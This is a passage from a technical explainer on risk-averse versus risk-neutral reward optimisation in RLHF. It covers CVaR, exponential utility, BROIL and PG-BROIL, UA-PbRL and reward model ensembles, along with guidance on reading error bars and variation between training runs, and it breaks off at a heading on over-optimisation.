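# Risk-neutral and risk-averse optimisation of learned rewards, and how to tell whether the resulting policies differ

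## Means, lower tails and what it means for results to overlap

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Annotators compare answers, a second model learns from their choices to score any answer, and the language model is then trained to earn higher scores. The standard objective is the average score, which is risk-neutral because a gain on one answer offsets an equal loss on another. A risk-averse objective gives extra weight to the low end of the scores, which may mean the worst answers, the harshest raters, or the least favourable of several scoring rules that fit the same data. Interest in risk-averse training comes mainly from safety, because a model with a good average score can still produce rare, serious failures.

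Testing whether the risk-neutral and risk-averse objectives lead to different models takes some probability and statistics. The objectives coincide in more situations than one might expect, and two sets of results can overlap on a chart even when the difference between them is well established.

### The steps of RLHF

Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, describe the procedure in three steps. Developers begin by fine-tuning a pretrained model on example texts. The fine-tuned model then writes two responses, y₁ and y₂, to a prompt x, and annotators pick the better one. From many such choices developers fit a reward model r(x, y), which scores a response to a prompt. The usual link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model:

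P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp(r(x, y₁)) / [exp(r(x, y₁)) + exp(r(x, y₂))]

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response that scores one point higher than another response to the same prompt should win about 73% of comparisons. The model uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to every score for one prompt leaves the fit unchanged. This matters when a method compares scores across prompts.

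The last step is reinforcement learning. It adjusts the policy π, meaning the language model seen as a rule that gives each prompt a probability distribution over responses, so as to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the policy's probabilities move away from those of a fixed reference policy π_ref, normally the fine-tuned model from the first step. It equals β times the average of log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] over the policy's responses. The penalty keeps these responses similar to the text the reward model was trained on, where its scores are most reliable.

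### Quantiles, CVaR and exponential utility

Risk-averse methods replace the average of a random reward Z with another summary of it. The simplest is the α-quantile, the smallest value z for which the probability of Z ≤ z is at least a chosen tail fraction α. With α = 0.1, it marks the upper edge of the worst tenth of outcomes. People in finance call this quantile value at risk.

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is the mean of the worst α share of outcomes, so it reflects how bad the outcomes below a quantile are, which the quantile itself does not. At α = 1 it equals the ordinary mean, and as α shrinks it approaches the worst possible outcome. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses α in this sense. *Policy Gradient Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning* (Javed, Brown and colleagues, 2021) uses the opposite convention, so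 its α = 0.95 is a tail fraction of 0.05 here.

For a continuous distribution, CVaR is the average of all outcomes at or below the quantile. That recipe breaks down for discrete outcomes, where a lump of probability can sit across the boundary of the tail. Javed and colleagues meet this problem because they work with a finite sample of reward functions, and they turn to a formula that holds for any distribution. It comes from the approach of Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, a paper on financial portfolios:

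CVaR_α(Z) = max over η of { η − (1/α) · E[(η − Z)₊] }

Here (u)₊ means u when u is positive and zero otherwise, so the expectation is the average shortfall below a trial threshold η. Raising η by a small amount increases the first term by that amount and the subtracted second term by P(Z < η)/α times that amount. The two changes cancel when a share α of outcomes lies below η, that is, when η is the α-quantile. The formula also suits training because an algorithm can adjust η and the policy together by gradient steps. Liu and colleagues do this with a small network that predicts η for each prompt and tail fraction.

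Exponential utility instead gives every outcome some weight. The objective is to maximise E[−exp(−λr)], where a larger positive λ means stronger risk aversion. This is a case of maximising the expected utility of a return, E[U(R)], which *Entropic Risk Measure in Policy Search* (2019) sets out for reinforcement learning. Utilities are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them back into reward units using the certainty equivalent, −(1/λ) · log E[exp(−λr)]. This is the guaranteed reward with the same utility as the gamble, and it tends to the mean as λ goes to zero (*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Recursive Entropic Risk Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). For small λ it is approximately the mean minus λ/2 times the variance. *Epistemic Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning* (2019) gives this expansion with the opposite sign convention.

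Doubling every reward doubles CVaR but does not in general double the certainty equivalent. A value of λ can therefore be interpreted only relative to the reward model's scale, whereas α = 0.1 refers to the worst tenth of outcomes on any scale.

### A worked example

Suppose response A scores 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1, while response B always scores 0.5. The mean of A is 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, so a risk-neutral objective ranks A first. CVaR at α = 0.1, the mean of the worst tenth of outcomes, is −2 for A and 0.5 for B, so an objective that maximises it ranks B first.

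For larger tail fractions, the tail of A also includes some of the 1s. For any α of at least 0.1, the CVaR of A is [0.1 × (−2) + (α − 0.1) × 1] / α = 1 − 0.3/α.

| Tail fraction α | CVaR of A | CVaR of B | Higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −2 | 0.5 | B |
| 0.1 | −2 | 0.5 | B |
| 0.2 | −0.5 | 0.5 | B |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.5 | B |
| 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 | equal |
| 1 (the mean) | 0.7 | 0.5 | A |

The crossing point is α = 0.6, where the lower tail covers the worst 60% of outcomes. The row for α = 0.2 shows why the general formula is needed. The 0.2 quantile of A is 1, and averaging all outcomes at or below 1 gives 0.7, the mean of the whole distribution. With η = 1, the formula gives the correct value, 1 − 5 × 0.3 = −0.5.

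The ranking reverses at different points under other risk-averse measures. If responses are ranked by their α-quantile, A beats B at every α above 0.1, because A's quantile jumps from −2 to 1 at α = 0.1. Under exponential utility, the ranking reverses near λ = 0.37, as A's certainty equivalent falls from about 0.66 at λ = 0.1 to about −0.07 at λ = 1. A paper therefore has to give the risk measure and its parameter value, because "risk-averse" alone doesn't determine which response is preferred.

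### Three distributions under one name

The probabilities 0.9 and 0.1 in the example could come from three different distributions. Papers call all three "the reward distribution", although training against the tail of each has a different effect.

Reward uncertainty means not knowing which reward function is right. A limited set of demonstrations or comparisons fits many reward functions, and Bayesian methods assign each a posterior probability given the data. Response A would then have a 90% posterior probability of deserving a 1 and a 10% chance of deserving a −2. Javed and colleagues compute the policy's average return under each candidate reward function, which removes the effect of luck within a single episode, and then take the lower tail of those averages. Methods that train an ensemble of reward models and act on the lowest score apply the same idea to a handful of candidates. More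 data can reduce reward uncertainty, and if only one reward function remained, the risk-neutral and risk-averse objectives would be the same.

Raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken. For example, nine out of ten may like response A while the tenth finds it harmful. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a judgement but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was or whether the instructions asked for helpfulness or harmlessness. Their reward models output a distribution of scores for each response, and the risk-averse version uses the 0.01 quantile of that distribution as the response's score. The lower tail therefore covers different raters and criteria for a single response. Siththaranjan et al. stress that this spread does not represent a shortage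 of data and may remain even with unlimited data.

Outcome spread is the variation in scores that comes from the prompts and the policy's random choice of words when a reward model gives each response a single number. On this reading, A must be a policy whose responses score 1 nine times in ten, rather than a single response. Unlike disagreement among raters, outcome spread depends partly on the policy, since training can make bad responses less likely.

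Returns vary both between prompts and between responses to the same prompt, and the two kinds of variation are easy to confuse. Chaudhary and colleagues rank all the returns in a batch, whatever the prompt, and concentrate the update on the lowest, which directs training towards hard prompts. Liu and colleagues take the worst share of responses to each prompt and then average over prompts, so training focuses on responses that score badly for their prompt. (They write Chaudhary and colleagues' method in this per-prompt form too, although its gradient estimate uses one quantile for the whole batch.) Suppose there are two equally common prompts, an easy one on which every response scores 1 and a hard one on which every response scores −1. Pooled CVaR at α = 0.5 is −1, because the worst half of the returns all come from the hard prompt. Per-prompt CVaR is the average of 1 and −1, which is 0,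 the same as the mean.

Pooling scores across prompts is also a problem because the Bradley-Terry model fits only the differences between scores for the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the fit, but it can arbitrarily move that prompt into or out of the pooled tail. The sentiment and toxicity scores that Chaudhary and colleagues use in evaluation are less affected, because they come from classifiers that rate every text against the same categories.

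### When the objectives must agree

If one option's reward distribution is the other's shifted up by a constant, every measure above ranks it higher, because the mean, each quantile, CVaR at any α and the certainty equivalent all rise by that constant. The measures also agree under a weaker condition, called stochastic dominance, in which one option's quantiles are at least as high as the other's at every level.

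If each option's reward is normally distributed, CVaR at α = 0.1 is the mean minus 1.755 standard deviations. An option with a higher mean than another has the lower CVaR only if its standard deviation is larger by more than the gap in means divided by 1.755. When all options are about equally variable, risk-averse and risk-neutral training therefore tend to favour the same options.

Mean scores and lower quantiles can rank responses in the same order and still lead to different policies. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β), so the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. Replacing each response's mean score with its lower quantile leaves the optimal policy unchanged only if the scores of all responses to a prompt fall by the same amount.

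Liu and colleagues apply CVaR to the regularised reward, G = r(x, y) − β · log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)], which includes the KL penalty. Under this objective, risk-neutral and risk-averse optimisation also agree: the exact optimum is the same policy for every tail fraction α. When π is the optimal risk-neutral policy, the reward cancels and G has the same value for every response to a given prompt. With no spread in G, CVaR equals the mean at every α. No other policy can have a higher CVaR, because CVaR never exceeds the mean and no policy has a higher mean of G. Any difference between policies trained at α = 0.1 and α = 1 must therefore come from training that stops short of the optimum, a network that cannot represent it, or noise. If CVaR applies to r alone and the KL penalty stays outside, this argument fails and the optimal policies can differ.

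### Spread of outcomes and uncertainty about a mean

Even if two trained policies have different true means or tails, an experimenter sees only samples. A few statistical terms describe what the experimenter can infer from them.

The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores scatter, and for response A it is 0.9. The standard error measures how far an average of n scores is likely to lie from the true mean. For independent scores, it is the standard deviation divided by √n. Increasing the number of draws of A from 100 to 1,000 reduces the standard error from 0.09 to about 0.03, but the standard deviation stays near 0.9.

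A 95% confidence interval for a mean is usually the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. Over many valid studies, 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The factor of 1.96 is for large samples, and with only three training runs it rises to 4.30. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) defines a p-value as the probability of a test statistic at least as large as the observed one if every assumption behind the test were correct, including the hypothesis under test. That hypothesis is normally "no difference", and by convention researchers call a result significant when p is 0.05 or less. A large p-value does not establish that two policies are equal, because a small study will often miss a real difference. Power is the probability, calculated before the study, that a test will detect a difference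 of a given size if it exists.

Suppose we compare the average of 100 draws of A with B's constant 0.5. If that average happens to equal A's true mean of 0.7, the 95% interval runs from 0.52 to 0.88 and p is about 0.03. Power is only about 60%, so roughly four in ten such studies would miss the difference. With 159 draws, power reaches about 80%.

Collecting more draws does not change how much the outcomes overlap. B's score lies between A's two possible scores, and a draw from A falls below B one time in ten. With 1,000 draws, the gap of 0.2 between the means is about seven standard errors, which puts it beyond reasonable doubt. Two policies' reward distributions can look almost identical on a chart even when the difference in their means is this certain. They can also look well separated when each comes from a single training run and another run would have moved them.

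### Reading overlapping error bars

Suppose two policies have independent average scores, each with standard error s. Each 95% interval extends 1.96s either side of its average, so the intervals overlap until the averages are 2 × 1.96s = 3.92s apart. But independent errors partly cancel, so the standard error of the difference is √(s² + s²) = 1.41s, and the difference becomes significant at the 5% level at 1.96 × 1.41s = 2.77s. If the averages are between about 2.8s and 3.9s apart, the intervals overlap even though the difference is significant.

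In an example from Greenland and colleagues with unequal standard errors, the 95% intervals (1.04, 4.96) and (4.16, 19.84) overlap, yet the test of the difference gives p = 0.03. For independent estimates, p for the difference is below 0.05 if the 95% intervals do not overlap and above 0.05 if either interval contains the other estimate. When neither condition holds, one has to calculate the difference and its own interval.

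Scientists often wrongly conclude that two results don't differ because their error bars overlap. *Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling. Part 2* recounts informal polls in which a large majority judged two methods equivalent for this reason, although the difference was significant. *A “Significant” Shift in Statistical Interpretation in Ecology and Evolution* lists the same mistake among errors still habitual in ecology and evolution.

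The shortcuts apply only to 95% intervals, and many machine-learning charts show something else. Bars of one standard error stop overlapping when the means differ by 2s, but significance requires a difference of 2.77s. Bars of one standard deviation across individual outcomes do not shrink with more data and cannot show whether the means differ. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) reproduces an author checklist under which researchers should state whether a bar is a standard deviation or a standard error, and which source of variation it covers.

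The standard error of a difference also depends on whether the two sets of scores are independent. They usually aren't, because two policies usually answer the same prompts and both tend to do badly on the hard ones. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends taking the difference prompt by prompt and computing the standard error of those differences. If each set of scores has standard error s and their correlation is 0.5, the standard error of the difference falls from 1.41s to s. A gap of 1.96s is then significant, even though the separate intervals overlap along half their length. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. At 50% accuracy, an unpaired comparison needs a gap of about 11 percentage points. Pairing lowers that to 8, and also averaging over repeated answers lowers it to between 2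 and 4.

### Where the variation comes from

A standard error covers only the sources of variation that the experimenter has sampled. For a trained language model there are at least four: the sampled response, the prompt, the judge and the training run.

Scores vary because the policy samples its responses at random and because prompts differ in difficulty. Miller splits the variance of an average score into these two parts. More answers per prompt reduce the part due to sampling, but only more prompts reduce the part due to difficulty. In his example, with pass-or-fail scoring and difficulty spread evenly, two answers per prompt instead of one cut the variance by a third, and no number of answers can cut it by more than two thirds. Wang finds that the sampling part is typically larger in paired comparisons, so repeated answers are worthwhile. He also warns against repeating an evaluation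 on one fixed set of prompts and reporting the spread of the results as the total error, since that omits the error from the choice of prompts.

The judge is a source of variation whether it is a person, a reward model or another language model. Evaluations of trained policies often use a gold reward, a judge that played no part in training and stands in for the true objective. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) examines language models as judges and found that 44.7% of the variance in single scores was noise within a question. Averaging repeated calls reduces that noise but not a judge's consistent biases. *Evaluating Whether LLMs Can Reliably Connect the DOTs?* (2026) added a second judge and found that the gap between one pair of models barely changed, while the order of another pair reversed.

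Variation between training runs bears most directly on claims about objectives. Two runs of the same recipe with different random seeds produce different policies. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) held the data, settings and benchmark fixed and changed only the seed, which set the initial weights of the trainable adapter and the order of the data. The resulting variance was roughly twice the sampling variance that papers commonly report.

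*Why2Speak* (2026) trained three runs under each of two reward objectives and measured how far the model's behaviour depended on its reasoning. One objective gave +0.046, −0.070 and +0.110, and the other gave +0.080, +0.110 and +0.063. The averages differ by about 0.056, which is roughly one standard error of the difference, so the six runs do not show that the objectives differ in effect, although each run showed a statistically significant effect against its own controls.

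Seeds do not always matter this much, and an experimenter cannot know in advance whether they will. In *Consensus as Privileged Context for Label-Free Self-Distillation* (2026), three training runs of CANON, a self-training method for mathematics, had a standard deviation of 0.3 points, about the same as the variation from re-sampling one model's answers.

With R training runs, n prompts common to all runs and K responses per prompt, the variance of a method's average score is roughly

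σ²_run / R + σ²_prompt / n + σ²_response / (R · n · K)

where each σ² is the variance that one level contributes. More prompts and more responses shrink the last two terms and leave the first alone. An experiment with one run per objective and 10,000 prompts can show that two particular policies differ. It gives no estimate of σ²_run, and so it cannot tell whether the training objective or the random seed made the difference.

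## Training against many possible reward functions: BROIL and PG-BROIL

Brown, Niekum and Petrik (2020) introduced BROIL in *Bayesian Robust Optimization for Imitation Learning*. The method computes the best policy exactly for an agent that is unsure of its reward function, so random seeds don't matter. It works when the task has a finite number of states and the agent knows how its actions change the state. PG-BROIL, which Javed and colleagues published a year later, trains the policy by trial and error instead, so random seeds matter again.

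### The BROIL objective and its linear program

BROIL takes a posterior over reward functions, usually as a set of samples, and looks for the policy π that maximises

λ · E[ψ(π, R)] + (1 − λ) · CVaR_α[ψ(π, R)]

where R is a reward function drawn from the posterior and ψ(π, R) is the policy's performance under it, normally its expected return. With λ = 1 the objective is risk-neutral, and with λ = 0 only the tail counts. A smaller λ therefore means stronger risk aversion, the reverse of the λ in exponential utility. Brown and colleagues keep some weight on the mean because a policy that looks only at the tail can be absurdly cautious, like an autonomous car that never merges onto a busy highway.

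The solution depends on a change of variables. Instead of the policy's probabilities, the solver looks for u(s, a), the expected discounted number of times the agent takes action a in state s. The return under reward function rᵢ is then the sum of rᵢ(s, a) · u(s, a), which is linear in u. To make sure that some policy could produce these visits, the program includes one constraint per state:

Σₐ u(s, a) = p₀(s) + γ · Σ P(s | s′, a′) · u(s′, a′)

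The left side counts visits to s. The right side adds the probability of starting there, p₀(s), to the discounted arrivals from every other state and action. For the CVaR term, the program adds a threshold η and a shortfall zᵢ for each reward function, with zᵢ at least 0 and at least η minus the return under rᵢ. It then maximises

λ · Σ pᵢ · (return under rᵢ) + (1 − λ) · [η − (1/α) · Σ pᵢzᵢ]

where pᵢ is the posterior probability of rᵢ. Everything is linear, so a standard solver finds the global optimum, and dividing each u(s, a) by the total for its state gives the policy. Brown and colleagues solved a grid of 3,600 states in about two minutes on a laptop.

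One of their test cases is a machine that ages through four states. In each state the owner can replace parts at a fairly predictable cost or do nothing, which is cheap on average but has a small chance of being very expensive, especially late in the machine's life. They sampled 2,000 reward functions and used a tail fraction of 0.01, which they write as α = 0.99, the same convention as Javed and colleagues. The risk-neutral policy never replaces anything, while the policy for λ = 0 sometimes replaces parts in the second and third states and always does in the fourth.

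This comparison has no training noise, but it does have sampling noise, because the worst 1% of 2,000 reward functions is only 20 functions, and a new sample would contain a different 20.

In the other case, the agent sees one demonstration on a grid of white and red cells and must infer the penalty for each colour. When ψ was the return, the risk-averse policy (λ = 0) still crossed one red cell, because white cells might be penalised too and going around crosses more of them. When ψ was the return minus the demonstrator's return, the risk-averse policy avoided red cells entirely, because the demonstrator had visited only white cells.

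Brown and colleagues also report that BROIL beat two older methods on both mean and CVaR across the posterior. This result is partly guaranteed by the objective, since BROIL maximises a weighted sum of those two quantities. For λ strictly between 0 and 1, no other policy can do better on both. The comparison doesn't show which method does best under the true reward function.

### A shortcut and a detour

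Suppose four reward functions are equally likely. A shortcut returns 10 under three of them and −4 under the fourth, while a detour returns 6 under all four. With a tail fraction of 0.25, CVaR is the return under the worst reward function.

| | Mean | CVaR at α = 0.25 | BROIL objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 6.5 | −4 | 10.5λ − 4 |
| Detour | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The shortcut is better by 0.5 on average and worse by 10 in the tail, so it scores higher only if 10.5λ exceeds 10, which means λ above 0.952. Putting less than 5% of the weight on the tail is therefore enough to change the decision. Mixing the two routes doesn't help, because the objective is linear in the probability of taking the shortcut. The best policy switches from never taking it to always taking it as λ crosses 0.952.

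### How PG-BROIL trains a policy

The linear program needs a list of states and a model of the environment. A robot arm has continuous positions and its designer may not know the dynamics, so Javed and colleagues optimise the same objective by policy gradient, which makes actions more or less likely according to how well they turned out. Each update has five steps:

1. Run the current policy and record a batch of trajectories.
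2. Score every trajectory under each of the N reward functions. The averages v₁, …, v_N estimate the policy's return under each one. This takes extra arithmetic but no extra time in the environment.
3. Find the threshold η (σ in their notation) that gives the maximum in the general formula for CVaR, with the values vᵢ as the outcomes. As a function of η, the formula consists of straight segments that meet at those values, so it is enough to try each vᵢ in turn.
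4. Give reward function i the weight pᵢ · [λ + (1 − λ)/α] if vᵢ ≤ η, and pᵢ · λ otherwise.
5. For each action, compute its advantage under every reward function, meaning how much better it did than the policy's usual behaviour from that state. Add up the advantages with the weights from step 4, and make the action more likely if the total is positive.

The update follows a subgradient because CVaR has kinks where two reward functions swap places in the ranking. These kinks also cause trouble in step 3, as the shortcut example shows. A policy that takes the shortcut with probability q has a return of 6 + 4q under three reward functions and 6 − 10q under the fourth. Using either return as η gives the same result in step 3, 6 − 10q. If the algorithm picks the lower one, only the fourth reward function is in the tail. Raising q then lowers the objective at a rate of 10, so training with λ = 0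 moves towards the detour, as it should. If the algorithm picks the higher one, all four reward functions satisfy vᵢ ≤ η and each gets a weight of 1. The rates then add up to 4 + 4 + 4 − 10 = 2, so training moves towards the shortcut.

An implementation should therefore take the lowest of the tied values. Even then, the CVaR weights add up to more than 1 if the tail ends partway through the probability of a single reward function. With seven equally likely reward functions and a tail fraction of 0.05, the worst one gets a weight of (1/7)/0.05 = 2.86 instead of 1. A nominal λ of 0.5 then behaves like a λ of about 0.26, so the published λ values are best read as settings of the algorithm rather than exact weights in the objective.

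### Experiments with a known prior

Javed and colleagues first used three simulated tasks in which they gave the agent a distribution over reward functions, so it didn't have to learn the distribution from people.

In CartPole, a cart balances a pole and the reward is b times the cart's position, with seven possible values of b from −1 to 0.2. The left side pays more on average, and the centre is safe whatever b is. In a navigation task, a grey area lies between the robot and its goal. Crossing it adds 50, 40 or 0 to the reward with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2, and subtracts 40 or 500 with probability 0.05 each, for a mean of +5. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, but only the sign used here fits the stated mean and the results.) In Reacher, a two-joint arm can pass through a red area that has an 80% chance of a bonus of 2, a 10% chance of a penalty of 2 and a 10% chance of no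 effect.

The tail fractions were 0.05, 0.04 and 0.1. None exceeds the probability of the worst reward function in its task, so CVaR in these tasks is the return under that function.

As λ fell, CVaR rose and mean return fell in CartPole and in the navigation task. Javed and colleagues show these returns only as curves and don't state how many training runs produced them. The navigating robot went straight across the grey area at high λ, partly avoided it at λ = 0.45 and went almost entirely round it at low λ. The arm entered the red area in fewer episodes. In the navigation task, the policy for λ = 0 had a lower mean and a lower CVaR than the policy for λ = 0.2. Maximising CVaR alone should have given the λ = 0 policy the highest CVaR, so training must have fallen short. Javed and colleagues attribute this to reward functions switching abruptly in and out of the tail. Using the smoother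 entropic risk measure instead of CVaR gave similar results.

### Experiments with learned preferences

The other experiments inferred the reward function from a handful of comparisons between trajectories. A method called Bayesian REX drew 20 reward functions from the posterior, each a weighted sum of two or three features that the experimenters had chosen. Its standard version then trains a policy on the mean of those reward functions, which makes it the risk-neutral counterpart of PG-BROIL. (Neural reward models have far too many weights for this kind of sampling to be easy, and ensembles often stand in for the posterior.)

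TrashBot must collect rubbish in a white area without straying into a grey border, and it learns from three comparisons. The Reacher arm learns from five comparisons in which it never goes near the uncertain area, but it must then work when that area is sometimes in its way.

| Task and measure | Runs | PG-BROIL | Mean of the posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| TrashBot: rubbish collected | 10 | 8.4 ± 0.5 | 1.6 ± 1.3 |
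| TrashBot: steps in grey area | 10 | 0.1 ± 0.1 | 1.2 ± 1.7 |
| Reacher: steps in uncertain area | 3 | 1.7 ± 7.2 | 13.5 ± 35.0 |
| Reacher: steps at target | 3 | 102.0 ± 60.5 | 94.5 ± 70.1 |

These are averages plus or minus one standard deviation, and Javed and colleagues give no CVaR for these tasks. Four other baselines, including behavioural cloning and an imitation method that is averse to spread in outcomes, collected between 1.1 and 3.4 pieces of rubbish. In a third task, the Atari game Boxing, PG-BROIL scored 23.9 ± 13.5 over three runs, and the five baselines scored between −15.0 and 1.7.

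The standard deviation of 35.0 for Reacher must include variation between test episodes, because three non-negative run averages with a mean of 13.5 can have a standard deviation of at most 23.4. How much the three runs differed can't be worked out from the table. Even if 300 episodes per method counted as independent, the gap in steps at the target would be only about 1.4 standard errors. The gap in steps in the uncertain area would be nearly 6 standard errors, but a single unusual run could account for much of it. For Boxing, the gap to the best baseline is about 26 standard errors if the standard deviations are over 300 episodes. If they are over three runs, the gap is 2.7 standard errors, which isn't enough for significance with so few runs.

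The gap in rubbish collected is too large to be explained by variation between runs. With ten runs per method, it is about 15 standard errors, even if all of the spread comes from differences between runs. It is also large enough that it doesn't matter that Javed and colleagues chose λ = 0.8 because it gave the best results. The grey-area result is weaker, because an appendix table for the same number of training steps lists 2.04 steps there for PG-BROIL rather than 0.1.

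It is less clear whether risk aversion explains the rubbish result. The mean reward function rewards collecting rubbish and being in the white area roughly equally. A robot can do both at once, so the ideal risk-neutral policy would collect rubbish too. The risk-neutral robot mostly failed to learn this, and PG-BROIL may have done better because its reward signal was easier to learn from. Also, with 20 equally weighted samples, a tail fraction of 0.05 covers only one reward function.

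### Why an ambiguous region makes the difference visible

Nearly all these tasks contain an area that is good to enter under some reward functions and bad under others, and a way to avoid it. Entering looks attractive on average, but avoiding the area loses little reward. As in the shortcut example, the two objectives then favour very different behaviour, which is easy to score because the robot either enters the area or doesn't.

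A wide posterior changes the decision only if some available option reduces the agent's exposure to that uncertainty. Suppose the detour returned 9.5 under the first three reward functions and −4.5 under the fourth. Its mean would still be 6 and the agent would be as unsure as before, but it would choose the shortcut at every λ, because the shortcut would return 0.5 more than the detour under every reward function.

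The designers also built the relevant uncertainty into the posterior. The Reacher reward functions include a feature for being in the uncertain area, and the comparisons don't determine whether its weight is positive or negative. Without that feature, no reward function would have depended on whether the arm was in the area, so no tail fraction would have made the arm avoid it. The experiments show that PG-BROIL can act on a disagreement between reward functions in the posterior, but not how often ordinary tasks involve such a disagreement or whether a learned posterior would capture it. Javed and colleagues found that λ had little or no effect once the tail fraction reached 0.2, even though in the shortcut example optimising CVaR alone favours the detour up to a tail fraction of 0.875.

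### Uncertainty from rarely compared examples: UA-PbRL

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) applied the idea to larger models and a fixed set of preference data in *A Distributional Approach to Uncertainty-Aware Preference Alignment Using Offline Demonstrations*. Their method, UA-PbRL, treats a trajectory as uncertain if people have rarely compared it with others.

They describe each trajectory by the probability that it beats an average one. A neural network outputs a Beta distribution over that probability, and the distribution's two parameters act as counts of wins and losses. For example, 8 wins and 2 losses give a mean of 0.8 and a standard deviation of 0.12, while 80 wins and 20 losses give the same mean with a standard deviation of 0.04.

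A second network predicts a mean and a standard deviation for the reward at each step. Training draws rewards from these predictions, sums them over the trajectory, and uses a fixed number of iterations to move the total towards the value that best fits both the comparisons and the Beta distribution. The network then learns to predict the adjusted totals.

The resulting spread comes from stopping the iterations early, so it is not a posterior in the sense of PG-BROIL. Xu and colleagues prove that the iterations converge to the same best value from any starting point, which means that all draws for a trajectory would be identical if the iterations ran to convergence. They argue that the spread is still informative because it shrinks as the counts in the Beta distribution grow, but its size also depends on the number of iterations.

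The policy then maximises CVaR at α = 0.1 over the distribution of total return, which combines the spread of the predicted rewards with randomness in the environment. UA-PbRL draws each step's reward afresh, whereas PG-BROIL keeps one reward function for a whole trajectory. Independent errors partly cancel over a long trajectory, but a mistaken belief about a whole region would not.

For two simulated robots, Xu and colleagues trained the same system with the mean in place of CVaR, using four runs each:

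| Robot | Trained on | Mean return | CVaR at α = 0.1 | Steps in risky area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Mean | −1,768 ± 44 | −2,635 ± 104 | 53 ± 7 |
| Ant | CVaR | −1,896 ± 70 | −2,215 ± 99 | 22 ± 4 |
| Swimmer | Mean | −2,575 ± 188 | −4,070 ± 247 | 231 ± 30 |
| Swimmer | CVaR | −2,913 ± 184 | −3,498 ± 231 | 114 ± 12 |

The better tail and worse mean are the expected trade-off. If the standard deviations are over the four runs, the gaps in return are between 2.6 and 5.8 standard errors, all above the threshold of about 2.4 for significance. But the risky area also adds real noise to the robots' movements, so the policy may be avoiding variation in outcomes as much as uncertainty about the reward.

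In the language-model experiment, Xu and colleagues fine-tuned TinyLlama-1.1B and Llama-3-8B, both small models from 2024 or earlier, on 10,000 human comparisons that prioritised safety. GPT-4o compared the fine-tuned models' answers with those of the original models on 280 prompts from 14 categories of harm. The fine-tuned TinyLlama's answers won 61.1% of the time with UA-PbRL, 60.7% with a risk-averse version of distributional preference learning and 53.2% with ordinary RLHF. For Llama-3-8B, the figures were 65.7%, 62.9% and 59.3%.

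On 280 prompts, the lead over distributional preference learning is one prompt for the smaller model and eight for the larger. The lead over ordinary RLHF is 22 and 18 prompts, or about 1.9 and 1.6 standard errors if the two sets of results are independent. A prompt-by-prompt comparison might find a clearer difference, but Xu and colleagues don't report one, and they don't say how many times they trained each model. They also left out the risk-neutral version of UA-PbRL that they had tested on the robots, so any real improvement over RLHF could come from the new reward model rather than from training on the tail.

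## Ensembles of reward models: average, minimum and variance penalty

When the reward model is a neural network, an ensemble often replaces the posterior that PG-BROIL relies on. Developers train several reward models on the same comparisons, changing only the random seed, and treat disagreement between their scores as reward uncertainty. The less information the comparisons provide about a response, the more the seed should influence its scores and the more those scores should differ.

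An ensemble is a rough stand-in for a posterior, because every member is trained on the same labels, including any mistaken ones. It is also coarse, since with five equally weighted members the CVaR equals the lowest score at every tail fraction up to 0.2.

### Three ways to combine the scores

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar et al., 2023) compares three rules for combining the scores r₁, …, r_K of K reward models into a single reward. In the table, four of five models score response A at 2 and the fifth scores it at −3, while all five score response B at 0.5. The penalty weight w (λ in the paper) is 0.5.

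| Rule | Reward | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | m = (1/K) · Σ rᵢ | 1 | 0.5 |
| Minimum | min rᵢ | −3 | 0.5 |
| Variance penalty | m − w · (1/K) · Σ (rᵢ − m)² | −1 | 0.5 |

The mean, which is risk-neutral, ranks A first, while the minimum and the variance penalty rank B first. All three combine the models' scores one response at a time. PG-BROIL instead averages each model's scores over everything the policy does, then takes the tail across models. Suppose one model scores two equally common responses 1 and −1, and another scores them −1 and 1. The policy's average is 0 under either model, but the average of the per-response minimums is −1.

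Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive the average, the minimum and the variance penalty from one formula, −b · log[(1/K) · Σ exp(−rᵢ/b)], where rᵢ is the score from the i-th of K reward models. This is the certainty equivalent under exponential utility, and b is the inverse of the risk-aversion parameter. The formula approaches the mean score as b grows and the minimum as b shrinks to zero. If the scores are normally distributed, it equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2b.

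For other distributions, the variance penalty can be too large. With b = 0.25, the formula gives response A a reward of −2.6, but the matching variance penalty (w = 2) gives −7, which is 4 points below the lowest score from any model in the ensemble. The variance is also hard to estimate from a small ensemble. Hahami and colleagues put the estimate's relative error at √(2/(K − 1)), or 71% for five models.

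The minimum and the variance penalty need scores that are comparable between models, but the Bradley-Terry model allows each reward model to add its own constant to its scores for each prompt. If one of five models scored all responses to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, the minimum would always be that model's score, and the other four would have no effect. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) therefore add a small term to the training loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison towards zero.

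### Over-optimisation and the gold reward

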